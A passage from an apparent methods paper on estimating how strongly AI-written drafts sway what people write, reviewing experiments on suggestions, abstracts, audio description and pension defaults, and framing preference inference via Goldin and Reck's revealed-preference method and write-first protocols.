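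Bhat and colleagues had a language model sort the text and the suggestions into 20 topics. They plotted each topic twice, once for each assistant, and fitted a line through the 40 points. For every extra percentage point that a topic took up in the suggestions, it took up 0.64 points more of the final text and 0.24 points more of the text that people typed themselves. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' posts.

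A second analysis looked at individual writers. Those who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in words they typed themselves. Each further suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.4 more words about it in the post, about two of which the writer had typed.

The experiment randomised whether an assistant was positive or critical, but not which topics it suggested. The slope of 0.64 is therefore as ambiguous an estimate of λ as a slope from a log of edits. The true λ could be 0.4, or only 0.1 if the suggestions were closer to what people would have written anyway.

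The figures for self-typed text are more prone to this problem, although they leave out sentences that people merely accepted, because the next suggestion continues the text people type. This raises the odds ratio even for someone who ignores every suggestion.

A better estimate would still use the random assignment. For each topic, a researcher could take its share of suggestions under the positive assistant minus its share under the critical one, calculate the same difference for posts, and divide the second difference by the first. The topics people already wanted to write about would then cancel out, as they do for slant. But the ratio for addiction would also include the effect of every other critical suggestion, since someone who has just read about bullying may think of addiction without seeing it suggested.

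Isolating the effect of a single suggestion would require the system to choose the suggestion's topic at random at each pause, whatever the person had typed. Some suggestions would then fit badly, and people might learn to ignore them. Earlier suggestions could also affect what people write after later ones, so the analysis would have to account for their order.

### Human-written and AI-written abstracts

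*Accepted with Minor Revisions* reports an experiment in which 297 people with a background in computer science each edited complete abstracts for three published papers. The researchers randomly assigned participants either the original abstracts or versions that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. They also randomised whether they disclosed the source. Participants could earn a bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted an abstract they had edited. The table gives the average size of the edits in characters.

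| Abstract | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 310 | 248 |
| AI-written | 245 | 211 |

Participants made smaller edits to the AI-written abstracts than to the human-written ones, either because the AI-written abstracts influenced them more or because those abstracts needed less work. When participants didn't know the source, they did rate the AI-written abstracts as more readable, at 73 out of 100 against 68.

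Disclosing who wrote the abstracts reduced edits to the human-written ones by a fifth. Disclosure should not change prior preferences, so the most likely explanation is that people deferred more to a text they knew a person had written. The evidence for this is modest, because the reported p-value of 0.045 comes from a test that treats the abstracts as independent, although each participant edited three, probably in similar ways. For AI-written abstracts, the reduction was smaller and not statistically significant.

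λ can be roughly estimated from a follow-up study, though not from these edit sizes. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* reuses 869 of the 891 editing logs and scores the abstracts on several properties before and after editing. These include agency (how clearly a sentence shows who does what), structure (how directly it links its subject, verb and object) and coherence (how well the sentences connect). Dividing the gap in scores between AI-written and human-written abstracts after editing by the same gap before editing gives this estimate of λ.

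| Property | Gap before editing | Gap after editing | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Structure | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Coherence | −0.25 | −0.18 | 0.72 |

The paper also prints a second, slightly different set of averages, which gives 0.63, 0.63 and 0.80, so the estimates are reliable only to about one decimal place. Before editing, the abstracts differed too little on two other properties for the division to be meaningful.

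A λ of 0.6 to 0.8 is high for people who made about 300 individual edits to each abstract. The researchers interpret the remaining gap as a failure of human editing. The participants may instead have had no view on these properties. Few people have a preferred number of words between a subject and its verb, and they leave features they don't notice as they were in the draft. A model trained on the edited abstracts would learn GPT-4o's patterns of sentence structure, even though the participants had never chosen them.

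Knowing the source also changed the kind of edit. Participants with a master's degree or more restructured less and substituted more when they knew that an abstract came from an AI. Disclosing that a person had written it raised the share of restructuring by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the share of substitution by 17.7. Disclosure may therefore raise λ for wording while lowering it for structure, which a single measure of edit size would miss.

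### Drafts that differ in several features at once

When researchers randomise whole drafts, they can be confident that the drafts caused the difference in the final texts. They may still not know which feature of the drafts was responsible, because the drafts often differ in several ways at once. GPT-4o's abstracts differed from the originals in agency, structure, coherence and readability. Text from the critical and positive assistants differed in topic as well as stance, with the critical text mentioning addiction and bullying and the positive text mentioning global connections.

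The same problem is more visible in a study of audio description, the narration that tells blind and low-vision viewers what is happening on screen. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Ihorn and colleagues (2026) had 30 beginners each describe five two-minute videos. They described one from scratch, two from drafts by a model told only to describe the scene, and two from drafts by a system that followed professional guidelines. They took 31 minutes on average with the unguided drafts and 14 with the guided ones. They deleted 11.3 clips (separately timed pieces of narration) per video from the unguided drafts and 1.1 from the guided ones.

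These numbers give a rough estimate of λ for the number of clips. The unguided drafts averaged 37 clips and the guided drafts 19, counting each video once. After the average deletions and insertions, about 28 and 18 clips would remain. The difference would shrink from 18 clips to about 10, so λ is about 10/18, or a little over one half. The estimate is rough because participants did not edit every draft equally often, and because one neuroscience video accounted for 64% of all deletions from the unguided drafts.

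The edits to the timing fit the model as well. Some clips pause the video while the narrator speaks, and others fit into a gap in the dialogue. The unguided drafts used many pauses and the guided drafts few. With the unguided drafts, 80% of the changes between the two types removed a pause, and with the guided drafts 86% added one, so people edited both kinds of draft towards the middle. (Part of this is arithmetic, since a draft with hardly any pauses has hardly any to remove.)

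The experiment doesn't show which difference between the drafts saved the 17 minutes. The guided drafts were shorter for every video, paused the video less often and usually had fewer clips, and a professional describer found their content more useful. The closest match was a cooking video for which both drafts had 24 clips and about 300 words, but even there the unguided draft paused the video seven times and the guided one once. Do and colleagues can conclude that the better drafts saved work, which is what a developer choosing between the two systems needs to know, but estimating λ for length would require a different experiment.

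Suppose that a researcher compares a neutral 100-word draft with a friendly 140-word draft, and people send 110 and 142 words. Dividing 32 by 40 gives λ = 0.8 for length. Now suppose that the researcher had also tested the other two combinations of tone and length, with these average final lengths:

| Tone of the draft | 100-word draft | 140-word draft |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 110 | 122 |
| Friendly | 130 | 142 |

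Within either row, 40 more words in the draft add 12 words to the message, so λ for length is 0.3. The other 20 words come from the tone, perhaps because people who read a friendly draft add their own greeting. The first comparison ran diagonally across the table, so its estimate for length included the effect of tone.

### Minimal edits and factorial designs

One way to avoid the diagonal is a minimal edit, which changes only one feature of a draft. In the example, the researcher would write the neutral draft at both lengths and compare only the top row. This works well for features that are easy to swap, such as the greeting or a recommendation in the last sentence. Length is harder because the extra 40 words need content. If they repeat earlier points, people will probably cut them, and if they add useful advice, people may keep them. The two versions would give different values of λ,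 each correct for its own wording. The result also applies only to neutral drafts until someone tests a friendly one.

A factorial design randomly assigns all four drafts, so tone and length vary independently. It makes better use of the participants because everyone counts in both comparisons. With 400 people, 200 get a short draft and 200 a long one, while 200 get a neutral draft and 200 a friendly one. Splitting the same 400 people equally between two minimal-edit experiments would leave only 100 in each group.

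The full table also shows whether λ for length depends on tone, which no single minimal edit can show. Estimating this dependence takes more data, because with equal groups and similar variation in each, the standard error of the difference between the two rows' effects is twice that of the average effect. Five features with two levels each already make 32 combinations, and some are implausible, such as a stiffly formal draft full of jokes. People may reject those drafts outright, which would lower λ for reasons that don't apply to the drafts they normally see.

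A factorial design is usually the better choice for a developer who wants to correct preference data on several features, while minimal edits suit a question about one feature. In both designs, the manipulation check should cover the features meant to stay constant as well as the ones that changed. Each condition also needs several drafts. If there is only one friendly draft and it contains a memorable phrase, adding participants will not separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of the phrase.

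Some features of a draft, such as its slant and its topics, cannot be completely separated. It is hard to argue for more than a sentence or two that social media is bad without naming a particular harm, so a critical slant nearly always brings critical topics with it. But both assistants suggested text about friends and family, so an experimenter could keep to that topic and randomise only whether the suggestion says social media brings people closer or drives them apart.

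## Inferring preferences from choices that change with the draft

Randomised drafts show how strongly drafts influence people, but not what those people wanted. Suppose a company randomly gives half its staff email drafts ending with a line such as "Please let me know if you have any questions", and gives the other half the same drafts without it. In the first group, 70% send the line, while 20% of the second group add it. Including the line in the draft raises its use by 50 percentage points, but the company still doesn't know how many of its staff want it.

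Economists have the same problem with default options. Far more employees join a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up, so neither participation rate can be taken as the share who want a pension. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) proposes a solution. It uses "frame" for any feature of a decision, such as the default, that can change what people choose without changing what they prefer. A person's choice reveals a preference if they would choose the same option under opposite frames; otherwise, it shows only that the frame affects them.

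A draft is like a default because it stays in place until someone changes it. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default."

### Counting the people who go against the draft

Let Y0 be the share of people whose final text has the closing line when the draft lacks it, and Y1 the share when the draft has it. Assume for now that nobody would add the line when the draft lacks it but delete it when the draft has it. Then anyone who adds the line would also keep it if the draft had it, so Y0 is the share who send the line either way. Anyone who deletes the line would not add it if the draft lacked it, so 1 − Y1 is the share who leave it out either way. The remaining share, Y1 − Y0, follows the draft.

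| How people respond | Share | Closing-line example |
|---|---|---|
| Send the line with either draft | Y0 | 20% |
| Leave it out with either draft | 1 − Y1 | 30% |
| Follow the draft | Y1 − Y0 | 50% |

People in the top two rows are consistent users, meaning that their final text has the same feature whichever draft they receive. They make up 1 − (Y1 − Y0) of the staff, or 50%. The share of consistent users who want the line is

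Y0 / (Y0 + 1 − Y1) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%

Each person needs to see only one draft. The drafts are assigned at random, so the 20% from one group and the 30% from the other both apply to the whole staff.

The company still can't list all its consistent users. Users who added or deleted the line are consistent, but those who kept it may have wanted it or may have followed the draft.

The calculation does not show what the followers want. If none of them want the line, 20% of the staff do, and if all of them want it, 70% do. The share of the whole population that wants the feature therefore lies between Y0 and Y1. More participants would make the estimates of Y0 and Y1 more precise but would not narrow the gap between them. With 200 people per draft, the 40% estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, by a formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018). If the draft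 had more influence, so that Y0 was 5% and Y1 was 90%, only 15% of people would be consistent. The standard error would double to about 8 points, and the bounds would be so wide that they would be nearly useless.

These results fit the working model. For a feature that is either absent (0) or present (1), the average λ is Y1 − Y0, so the share of consistent users is 1 − λ. The model also gives an average prior preference of Y0/(1 − λ), or 40%. This matches the figure for consistent users, but in the model it applies to the whole staff, because the model assumes that how easily people are influenced is unrelated to what they want. Goldin and Reck treat that as a separate assumption, which a researcher may or may not accept.

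### Four assumptions, translated to drafts

Goldin and Reck's first assumption, frame separability, is that people's preferences do not depend on the frame. If someone chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season is not a frame, because it changes which of the two they would rather have. For drafts, the assumption means that including a closing line in the draft does not change whether people want one. The assumption still holds if someone keeps the line only because deleting it is a nuisance, since they still prefer the email without it.

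The separability assumption does not allow for persuasion. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues thought the suggestions sounded like they came from someone knowledgeable, and "started believing" them. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) drops the assumption for recommendations and best-seller labels, and lets the frame raise the value that a buyer sees in a product. For drafts, the right approach depends on which preference is being inferred. Separability holds by definition for P, what the person would have written with no draft, and a persuaded person counts as someone who followed the draft. The assumption can easily fail if the aim is to infer what the person wants after reading the draft.

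Frame exogeneity means that the frame a person gets is unrelated to how they would choose. Randomly assigning drafts guarantees this, but it may not hold in an ordinary log.

The consistency principle is that people who choose the same thing under both frames prefer what they choose. It fails when some other bias affects them under both. In one of Goldin and Reck's examples, impatient people take a smaller payment now over a larger one later, whichever is the default, although waiting would be better by their own long-term standards. With emails, both drafts might be long and polished, but only one might have a closing line. Someone who would have written only two lines unaided may keep the closing line in one draft and add it to the other, because the email seems unfinished without it. They send the line either way, but their P does not include it.

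Finally, frame monotonicity is the assumption behind the table above: a draft never pushes anyone away from what it contains.

### Writers who argue back

Some writers argue against a suggestion, as two of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees did, but this does not necessarily violate monotonicity. A writer who thinks social media is harmful may answer a cheerful suggestion with harsher criticism than they had planned, but they would have argued that it is harmful anyway. That writer is consistent for the feature "argues that social media is bad", even if λ is negative for how harshly they argue. Monotonicity fails only for contrarians, who would argue against the assistant whether it praised or criticised social media.

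Film reviewers in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) mostly behaved as monotonicity requires. Suggestions had little effect on writers who completely disagreed with the system's view of the film, while writers who partly disagreed moved towards it. One reviewer thought their review would have been more positive without the constant negative suggestions. Accounts like these suggest that contrarians are rare but can't rule them out.

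A few contrarians widen the bounds only a little. Suppose they make up a share d of the staff. They add the line when the draft lacks it, so only Y0 − d send it with either draft. They also leave it out when the draft includes it, so only 1 − Y1 − d leave it out with either draft. The bounds become Y0 − d and Y1 + d. With 5% contrarians, between 15% and 75% of the staff want the line. With no assumed limit on d, the bounds are 0% and 90%, because d can't exceed the 20% who added the line.

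Contrarians also pull the estimated share of consistent users who want the line towards one half, because they are counted as wanting it in one group and as not wanting it in the other. If 5% of users are contrarians, the true share is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%, but the formula still gives 40%.

Researchers can look for contrarians by comparing subgroups. For example, they can ask people beforehand whether stock phrases annoy them. If those who say yes are less likely to send the line when the draft includes it, monotonicity is false. Goldin and Reck ran this check on their pension data and found that automatic enrolment raised participation in every demographic group. Passing the check makes monotonicity more plausible, but each group could still include a minority of contrarians.

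### Length and other features with more than two values

Goldin and Reck extend the method to ordered options by splitting them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message has more than 100 words or more than 110. Omar, from the earlier example, wants 120 words and has a λ of 0.5. He sends 110 words with a 100-word draft and 160 with a 200-word draft. With both drafts, he answers yes to "more than 105 words?" and no to "more than 165?". For thresholds from 110 to 159, his answer depends on the draft. The method therefore places his preference between 110 and 160 words, a range that includes the 120 he wants.

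The method would go wrong if Omar wanted 60 words. He would send 80 words with the shorter draft and 130 with the longer one, and a researcher using the method would conclude that he wants at least 80. The consistency principle fails here because both drafts lead him to send more words than he wants. To avoid this, one draft has to be shorter than nearly everyone wants and the other longer, which may require drafts so short or so long that some people discard them.

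A single draft can also move people in opposite directions. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (2025) reports this for retirement saving, where the direction depended on what people would have chosen without the default. The 150-word draft in an earlier example also moved people's messages in opposite directions. This does not violate monotonicity, because monotonicity compares one draft with another.

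### From consistent users to everyone

To narrow the range of 20% to 70%, the company has to assume something about the people who follow the draft. The simplest assumption is that they want the line as often as consistent users do, in which case 40% of the whole staff would want it. Goldin and Reck call this assumption consistency independence and expect it to fail in many applications. If changing a draft takes effort, people will do it only when they care enough. Staff who detest stock phrases will delete the line, while those who would mildly like one won't bother to add it, so the followers would want the line more often than the consistent users and 40% would be too low.

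Comparing people within similar groups can help. Suppose that half of the staff are junior and half senior, with these results:

| Staff | Y0 | Y1 | Consistent users | Consistent users who want the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 30% | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Senior | 10% | 50% | 60% | 17% |
| All | 20% | 70% | 50% | 40% |

If followers and consistent users of the same rank have the same preferences, about 46% (the average of 75% and 17%) of the staff want the line. The overall figure of 40% gives too much weight to senior staff, who make up 60% of the consistent users. Rank may not capture everything that matters. For example, junior staff who feel strongly about closing lines may differ from those who don't.

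A researcher can also change how easily people are swayed without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck call such a change a decision quality instrument, and suggest varying time pressure or the paperwork needed to reject a default. The company could give a random half of its staff a button that adds or removes the closing line in one click. Suppose the button raises Y0 from 20% to 30% and lowers Y1 from 70% to 60%. Consistent users then make up 70% of the staff, up from 50%. Of that increase, 10 points come from people who now add the line and 10 from people who now delete it, so half of the newly consistent users want it.

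The share of consistent users who want the line rose from 40% to about 43% as consistent users grew from 50% to 70% of the staff. Extrapolating linearly from these two points gives about 47% if everyone were consistent. But 30% of the staff followed the draft even with the button, and the estimate for them depends entirely on the trend continuing. The appendix describes how to fit curves to more than two points.

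The instrument must also not change people's preferences, which is harder to ensure when it makes them think. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) examines whether asking writers to justify their decisions in writing makes them less likely to accept AI suggestions uncritically. When writers accepted a suggested interpretation, 15 of the reasons they gave were vague endorsements, while 7 cited clearer or more specific wording. Some people may therefore still follow the draft when asked for reasons. Others may form a preference they did not have before. To test for this second problem, Goldin and Reck suggest trying the instrument where there is no frame. If people who write without a draft include the closing line more or less often when they have to justify their choice, the request itself changes what they want.

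### Who wants a pension?

Goldin and Reck applied their method to 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm, using data from an earlier study by Madrian and Shea. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the firm's pension plan. From then on, the firm enrolled them automatically, at 3% of salary, unless they opted out. The firm did not randomise the default, so the comparison assumes that people hired in the year before the change would have responded to each default like those hired in the year after. Participation was 49.1% before the change and 85.9% after.

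By the formulas above, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The table gives Goldin and Reck's estimates for all employees. Every row after the first assumes that nobody does the opposite of the default.

| Assumption | Employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Some may do the opposite of the default | 35% to 100% |
| Nobody does the opposite of the default | 49% to 86% |
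| Preferring enrolment goes with being consistent, or is unrelated to it | 49% to 78% |
| Followers want what consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race want | 75% |
| Followers are the people with least at stake | 69% |

The data give some support to the third row. The highest-paid employees were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than the lowest-paid and, among consistent employees, about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. The bottom two rows give fairly similar estimates for the whole workforce but quite different ones for the followers, of whom 71% or 56% would prefer to enrol.

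Some evidence also suggests that the method recovered real preferences. The groups in which fewer consistent employees wanted to enrol were generally those whose members tended to leave the firm within two years, before they had the right to keep the employer's contributions, so they had a good reason not to join. But young and low-paid employees may also have been more short-sighted, and if they undervalued saving under both defaults, the consistency principle would fail for them.

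The bounds are most useful when the frame is weak. In *Opt-in or opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found that automatically enrolling low-income employees in Germany's public pension system raised participation by 23 percentage points, although most people opted out. If Goldin and Reck's assumptions hold there, the bounds are only 23 points wide and lie below one half, so we can conclude without extrapolating to the followers that most of these employees did not want to participate.

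### When a no-draft share can settle the question

The company could also have some of its staff write without a draft. The share of them who write the closing line (N) estimates the share of the whole staff whose prior preference includes it. N can also be used to estimate how many followers would have included the line without a draft. If N is 25%, those followers make up only 5% of the staff. Since all followers make up 50% of the staff, that is 10% of followers.

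N can also reveal a problem with the assumptions. If N were 10%, well below Y0, some people would have to be sending the line with either draft even though they would not have written it unaided. Polished drafts could cause this if they seem unfinished without a closing line.

It is less certain that N shows what people would want if writing took no effort, because a blank page favours leaving things out. A draft without the line also favours leaving it out, so N might be close to Y0 for that reason alone. Goldin and Reck accept a single condition as a point estimate only if everyone in it chooses what they prefer, and they doubt this often holds where defaults or the order of options affect choices.

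Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, tested Goldin and Reck's formula for consistent users against a neutral condition. They used an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech in which about 600 people said whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccination. The share who would stay unvaccinated was 34.2% when that was the default, 30.3% when vaccination was the default, and 33.5% with no default. The formula, extended to everyone by assuming consistency independence, predicted 31.5%, while a simple average of the shares under the two defaults gave 32.3%.

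Benkert and colleagues' own method came closest, at 33.8%. It relies on people taking longest to decide when they are nearly indifferent, and finds the response time at which both defaults imply the same share of people who prefer to stay unvaccinated. It assumes that, for equally strong preferences, people take equally long to accept a default whichever option is the default. That is doubtful for drafts, because people have to read a closing line to keep it, but can accept a draft without one and never think of adding it.

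The experiment is too small to rank the methods. With about 200 people per condition, each share has a standard error of roughly 3 points, nearly as large as the difference between the two defaults. Benkert and colleagues resampled the data for the two defaults 5,000 times, and the no-default share fell between the two resampled shares in only 2,743 of those samples.

The neutral condition also made people answer the question, while people who start with a blank page don't have to consider a closing line. A closer equivalent would require everyone to tick whether they want a closing line before they send the email. But this would make people think about a closing line when they might not have otherwise, so the design would no longer measure P.

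### People with no preference to recover

Some people who follow the draft may not care about closing lines either way. Goldin and Reck cite Baruch Fischhoff (1991) for the view that people whose choices depend on the frame have no preference that ought to count. On that view, the company should use only the 40% figure for consistent users, rather than average over the two drafts. If each draft goes to half of the staff, 45% of the emails will have the line, because the followers split evenly and pull the average towards one half.

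The bounds still describe behaviour correctly even if the followers have no preference. Between 20% and 70% of the staff would send the line under any random mix of the two drafts. The same range contains the share who would include it unaided, provided that anyone who makes the same choice with both drafts would also make it without one. Someone who has never thought about closing lines will still write an email with or without one, and P records which.

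The objection does affect what the company should do with P. If a follower includes a closing line in about half of their unaided emails, for no particular reason, then P for today's email is close to random, and training a model to reproduce it has little point. The company can distinguish this person from one with a settled habit by looking at several of their unaided emails, but one email isn't enough.

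## Experiments in which people write before they see a draft

In a write-first protocol, the researcher gives someone a task and records the version they write on their own. The researcher then shows them a draft for the same task and records the text they send. The person's own version estimates P for that person and that task, which neither a no-draft control nor randomised drafts can provide. Solving the working model for λ gives

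λ = (F − P) / (D − P)

Suppose Omar, from the earlier example, writes 120 words on his own, sees the 200-word draft and sends 160. His λ is 40/80, or 0.5. Ruth writes 160 words, sees the same draft and sends 160, so her λ is 0. Their edit logs were identical, but one message from each is enough to tell them apart when their first versions are recorded.

### The weight of advice

Psychologists call the same ratio the weight of advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes the judge-advisor system, the procedure they usually use to study advice. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. If a judge guesses that a bridge is 100 metres long, hears 200 and settles on 130, the weight of advice is 0.3. The weight of advice can be calculated for each person, whereas the anchoring index compares groups.

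The advisor in these experiments makes an estimate independently of the judge, as *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* explains. Many AI writing tools instead build their draft from what the person has just written. A tool that rewrites Omar's 120-word message might return 130 words, but it would have written 200 if given only the task. The experiment would then measure his reaction to a draft he would not get in ordinary use. Researchers can avoid this by generating the draft from the task before the person starts writing.

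### When the draft is close to the person's own version

A draft of 130 words would also make Omar's λ hard to measure. People change texts for many reasons, and if one of them adds 10 words to the final text, the estimate of λ rises by 10/(D − P). The increase is 0.125 when the draft is 80 words longer than the person's own version, 1 when it is 10 words longer, and 2 when it is 5 words longer. When D equals P, the ratio is undefined.

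Averaging everyone's ratios makes this worse, because the least reliable ones are often the largest. Suppose Omar's λ is 0.5 and someone else writes 195 words, sees the 200-word draft and sends 210. The second person's ratio is 15/5, or 3, so the average is 1.75. Dividing the total change by the total distance gives 55/85, or about 0.65. If some drafts are longer than people's own versions and others are shorter, the distances partly cancel in the totals, so researchers should fit a line that predicts F − P from D − P and use its slope.

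The slope is also biased because P appears on both sides. Someone who happens to write an unusually short first version will probably lengthen it on rereading, and most drafts will also be longer than what they wrote. The draft will therefore seem to have made them write more even if they ignored it. For example, suppose the distance between draft and first version has a standard deviation of 60 words, chance variation in the first version has a standard deviation of 20 words, and people correct all of the chance variation when they reread. The slope would then be 20²/60², or 0.11, even if the draft had no influence.

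### What people change without a draft

People change their texts on a second pass even without seeing a draft, so a write-first experiment needs a randomly assigned control group who write their own version and then revise it alone. This control group should get the same instructions and revision time as the people who see a draft.

Suppose that people who write 120 words and then revise without seeing a draft end up with 130. Omar would then probably have sent about 130 words after a second look. His 160 words are 30 above that baseline and the draft is 70 above it, so his λ falls from 0.5 to 30/70, or about 0.43.

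The control can also remove the bias in the slope. The researcher generates a draft for each person in the revise-alone group without showing it to them, then fits the same line. If the slope is s with hidden drafts and b with visible ones, then λ = (b − s)/(1 − s). With s = 0.11 and b = 0.5, λ is 0.44.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) includes such a control for judgements rather than texts. Participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed 32.7% of their answers when the AI's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% when it matched. The control was a supplementary experiment without a second opinion, in which people changed 4.0% of their answers.

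With two possible answers, the weight of advice is 1 for someone who switches to the AI's answer and 0 for someone who doesn't, so an average of 0.33 after disagreement means that people switched 33% of the time. They might have switched about 4 percentage points of that time anyway, without seeing the AI's answer. The true correction could be larger, because the AI probably disagreed more often about ambiguous sets of faces, and people would also have been less sure of those on their own. Randomising the AI's answer would remove this difference between the trials.

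The weight of advice is undefined when the AI agrees, because D equals P. But people changed their answers less often when the AI agreed than when they got no second opinion, so agreement also affected them, by confirming answers they might otherwise have reconsidered. The same could happen with text. Suppose Omar would have lengthened his 120-word text to 130 words on rereading, but leaves it alone after seeing a 120-word draft. Comparing the final text with his first version shows no change, but comparing it with the 130 words he would have sent shows that he moved all the way to the draft's length.

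Glickman and Sharot also found that people's first answers changed over the experiment. The AI had learned a bias towards "more sad" from slightly biased human answers. Participants gave that answer in 49.9% of trials before interacting with the AI, 50.7% during the first block with it and 61.4% during the last. People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's did not become more biased, so practice or fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Writing first prevents the current task's draft from influencing what someone writes, but earlier drafts can still influence it. The version someone writes for their first task in an experiment is therefore the safest estimate of P.

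### Replies that people wrote and then had rewritten

*Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the full protocol. The researchers randomly assigned 550 people to four groups and asked everyone to reply to two posts sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines. One group of 146 wrote a reply first and could then ask a Gemini model to rewrite it. Another group of 135 wrote without AI, and the other two groups could use AI from the start. The table gives averages per reply. The analytical score comes from text-analysis software and runs from 0 to 100.

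| | Own version, before rewriting | Submitted after rewriting | Written without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 54.6 | 90.7 | 56.1 |
| Analytical score | 42.5 | 63.0 | 40.0 |
| Factual claims | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Every write-first protocol assumes that people put full effort into their own version even when they know help is coming. If they put in less, that version would be a poor estimate of P. Comparing the first and last columns tests this assumption. People who knew help was coming wrote versions 1.5 words shorter than the replies of people who expected no help, with a standard error of about 3 words. They may have made slightly less effort, but a true difference of 10 words is unlikely.

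The 36 words that people added between their own version and the submitted one are not enough to calculate λ, which also requires the length of the model's rewrites. The 36 words also can't all be attributed to the model, because the people who wrote without AI had no separate revision stage. Their replies show what people write alone, but not what they would add if asked to improve it.

The kind of argument people used hardly changed. Between 85% and 94.5% of replies relied on logical argument or statistics, both before and after rewriting. Li and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserved people's approach to the task. That is true of the texts, but it does not show that people would have resisted a draft that took a different approach. The model was instructed to rewrite the person's reply, so its version probably kept the same kind of argument most of the time. If so, D was close to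 P, and the data provide little information about λ for this feature. Giving some participants a rewrite built around a personal story would test whether they resist a different approach.

### Suggestions that few students would have thought of

In *Think Before You Accept*, students in a university data science course had 20 minutes to write a proposal for analysing educational data. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 suggest four sound changes and four flawed ones to each proposal. The flawed changes were ones such as citing an invented theory with fictitious references or adding an irrelevant data source. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 65 to do so and write a reason for each decision. One student in the second group did not finish.

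| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No reason required | 81% | 65% |
| Written reason required | 86% | 41% |

The study had no revise-alone group, which matters more for the sound suggestions than for the flawed ones. Some students would have fixed an unclear sentence on rereading, so part of the 81% reflects changes they would have made anyway. Hardly anyone would independently add the same fictitious reference, so the acceptance rate for a suggestion like that is close to the suggestion's effect, even without a control. This is less true of the flawed suggestion to put the hypothesis after a long background section, which some students might have done by themselves. Researchers who can't include a revise-alone group could add a few harmless but unlikely suggestions to estimate how much suggestions influence writers.

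The effect of requiring reasons also shows that λ depends on how people respond to a draft as well as on its content. Of the students who didn't have to give reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions. They took a median of 53 seconds to decide, compared with 121 for the rest of that group. When reasons were required, 16% accepted all eight. A write-first experiment that asks people to explain each change would therefore probably underestimate the draft's influence in ordinary use.

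The students' first versions were a poor record of their prior preferences, because 45.7% of them said they had used AI to write those versions. Most of these students had used it to improve their writing, and eight had used it to generate part or all of the proposal. The course did not prohibit this at that stage, and it does not undermine the comparison between the two randomised groups. In a write-first experiment, though, P would already reflect one AI draft before the researcher showed anyone another. If both drafts had the same features, λ would be too low, because people would have moved towards the second draft before they saw it.

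### Eighty-six essays revised by people and by models

People have less opportunity to do this if they wrote before the tools were available. In addition to their randomised trial, Abdulhai and colleagues analysed essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the original essays and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked each model to revise the essays.

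The researchers compared word frequencies in each essay before and after revision using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the frequencies are identical. Most of the students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini's changed the vocabulary most, nearly three times as much as the students' did. The models also cut pronoun use by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. Even when asked for only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

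The students' revisions serve as a revise-alone control, except that the students had an expert's comments. Their divergence of 0.2 to 0.3 shows that people's texts change noticeably on a second pass even without an AI draft. A researcher who compared AI-assisted final texts with first versions would attribute all of this change to the AI draft.

The analysis cannot show how much the models' revisions would have influenced writers, because no writer decided which of the models' changes to keep. It includes the writer's own version, the version the writer revised alone and the model's draft, but not F. Suppose a model halves the number of pronouns and the writer would have left it about the same. With λ = 0.5, the writer would cut a quarter of the pronouns. With λ = 0.1, the writer would cut only 5%, which is about as much as the students changed such things on their own. The analysis is equally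 compatible with both values. It does show that the models' drafts differed enough from the writers' own revisions for λ to be measurable, so an experiment that let writers edit those drafts could measure it.

### Does writing first commit people to their version?

The main objection to write-first protocols is that writing a version may make people attached to it. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) argue that people who already hold an opinion weigh advice in a biased way. Omar might defend his 120 words because he has just written them, even though he would have accepted most of the 200-word draft if he had seen it first. The λ estimated from a write-first experiment would then understate the draft's influence in ordinary use, where the draft usually comes first.

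Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to list as many arguments as they could for a claim about health. They randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 from the start and half to use it only after writing at least three ideas of their own. The ideas of people who started with the model were more similar to the model's, with an average similarity score of 0.899 against 0.648 (p = 0.006). These people also listed fewer ideas, 3.9 against 5.6, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

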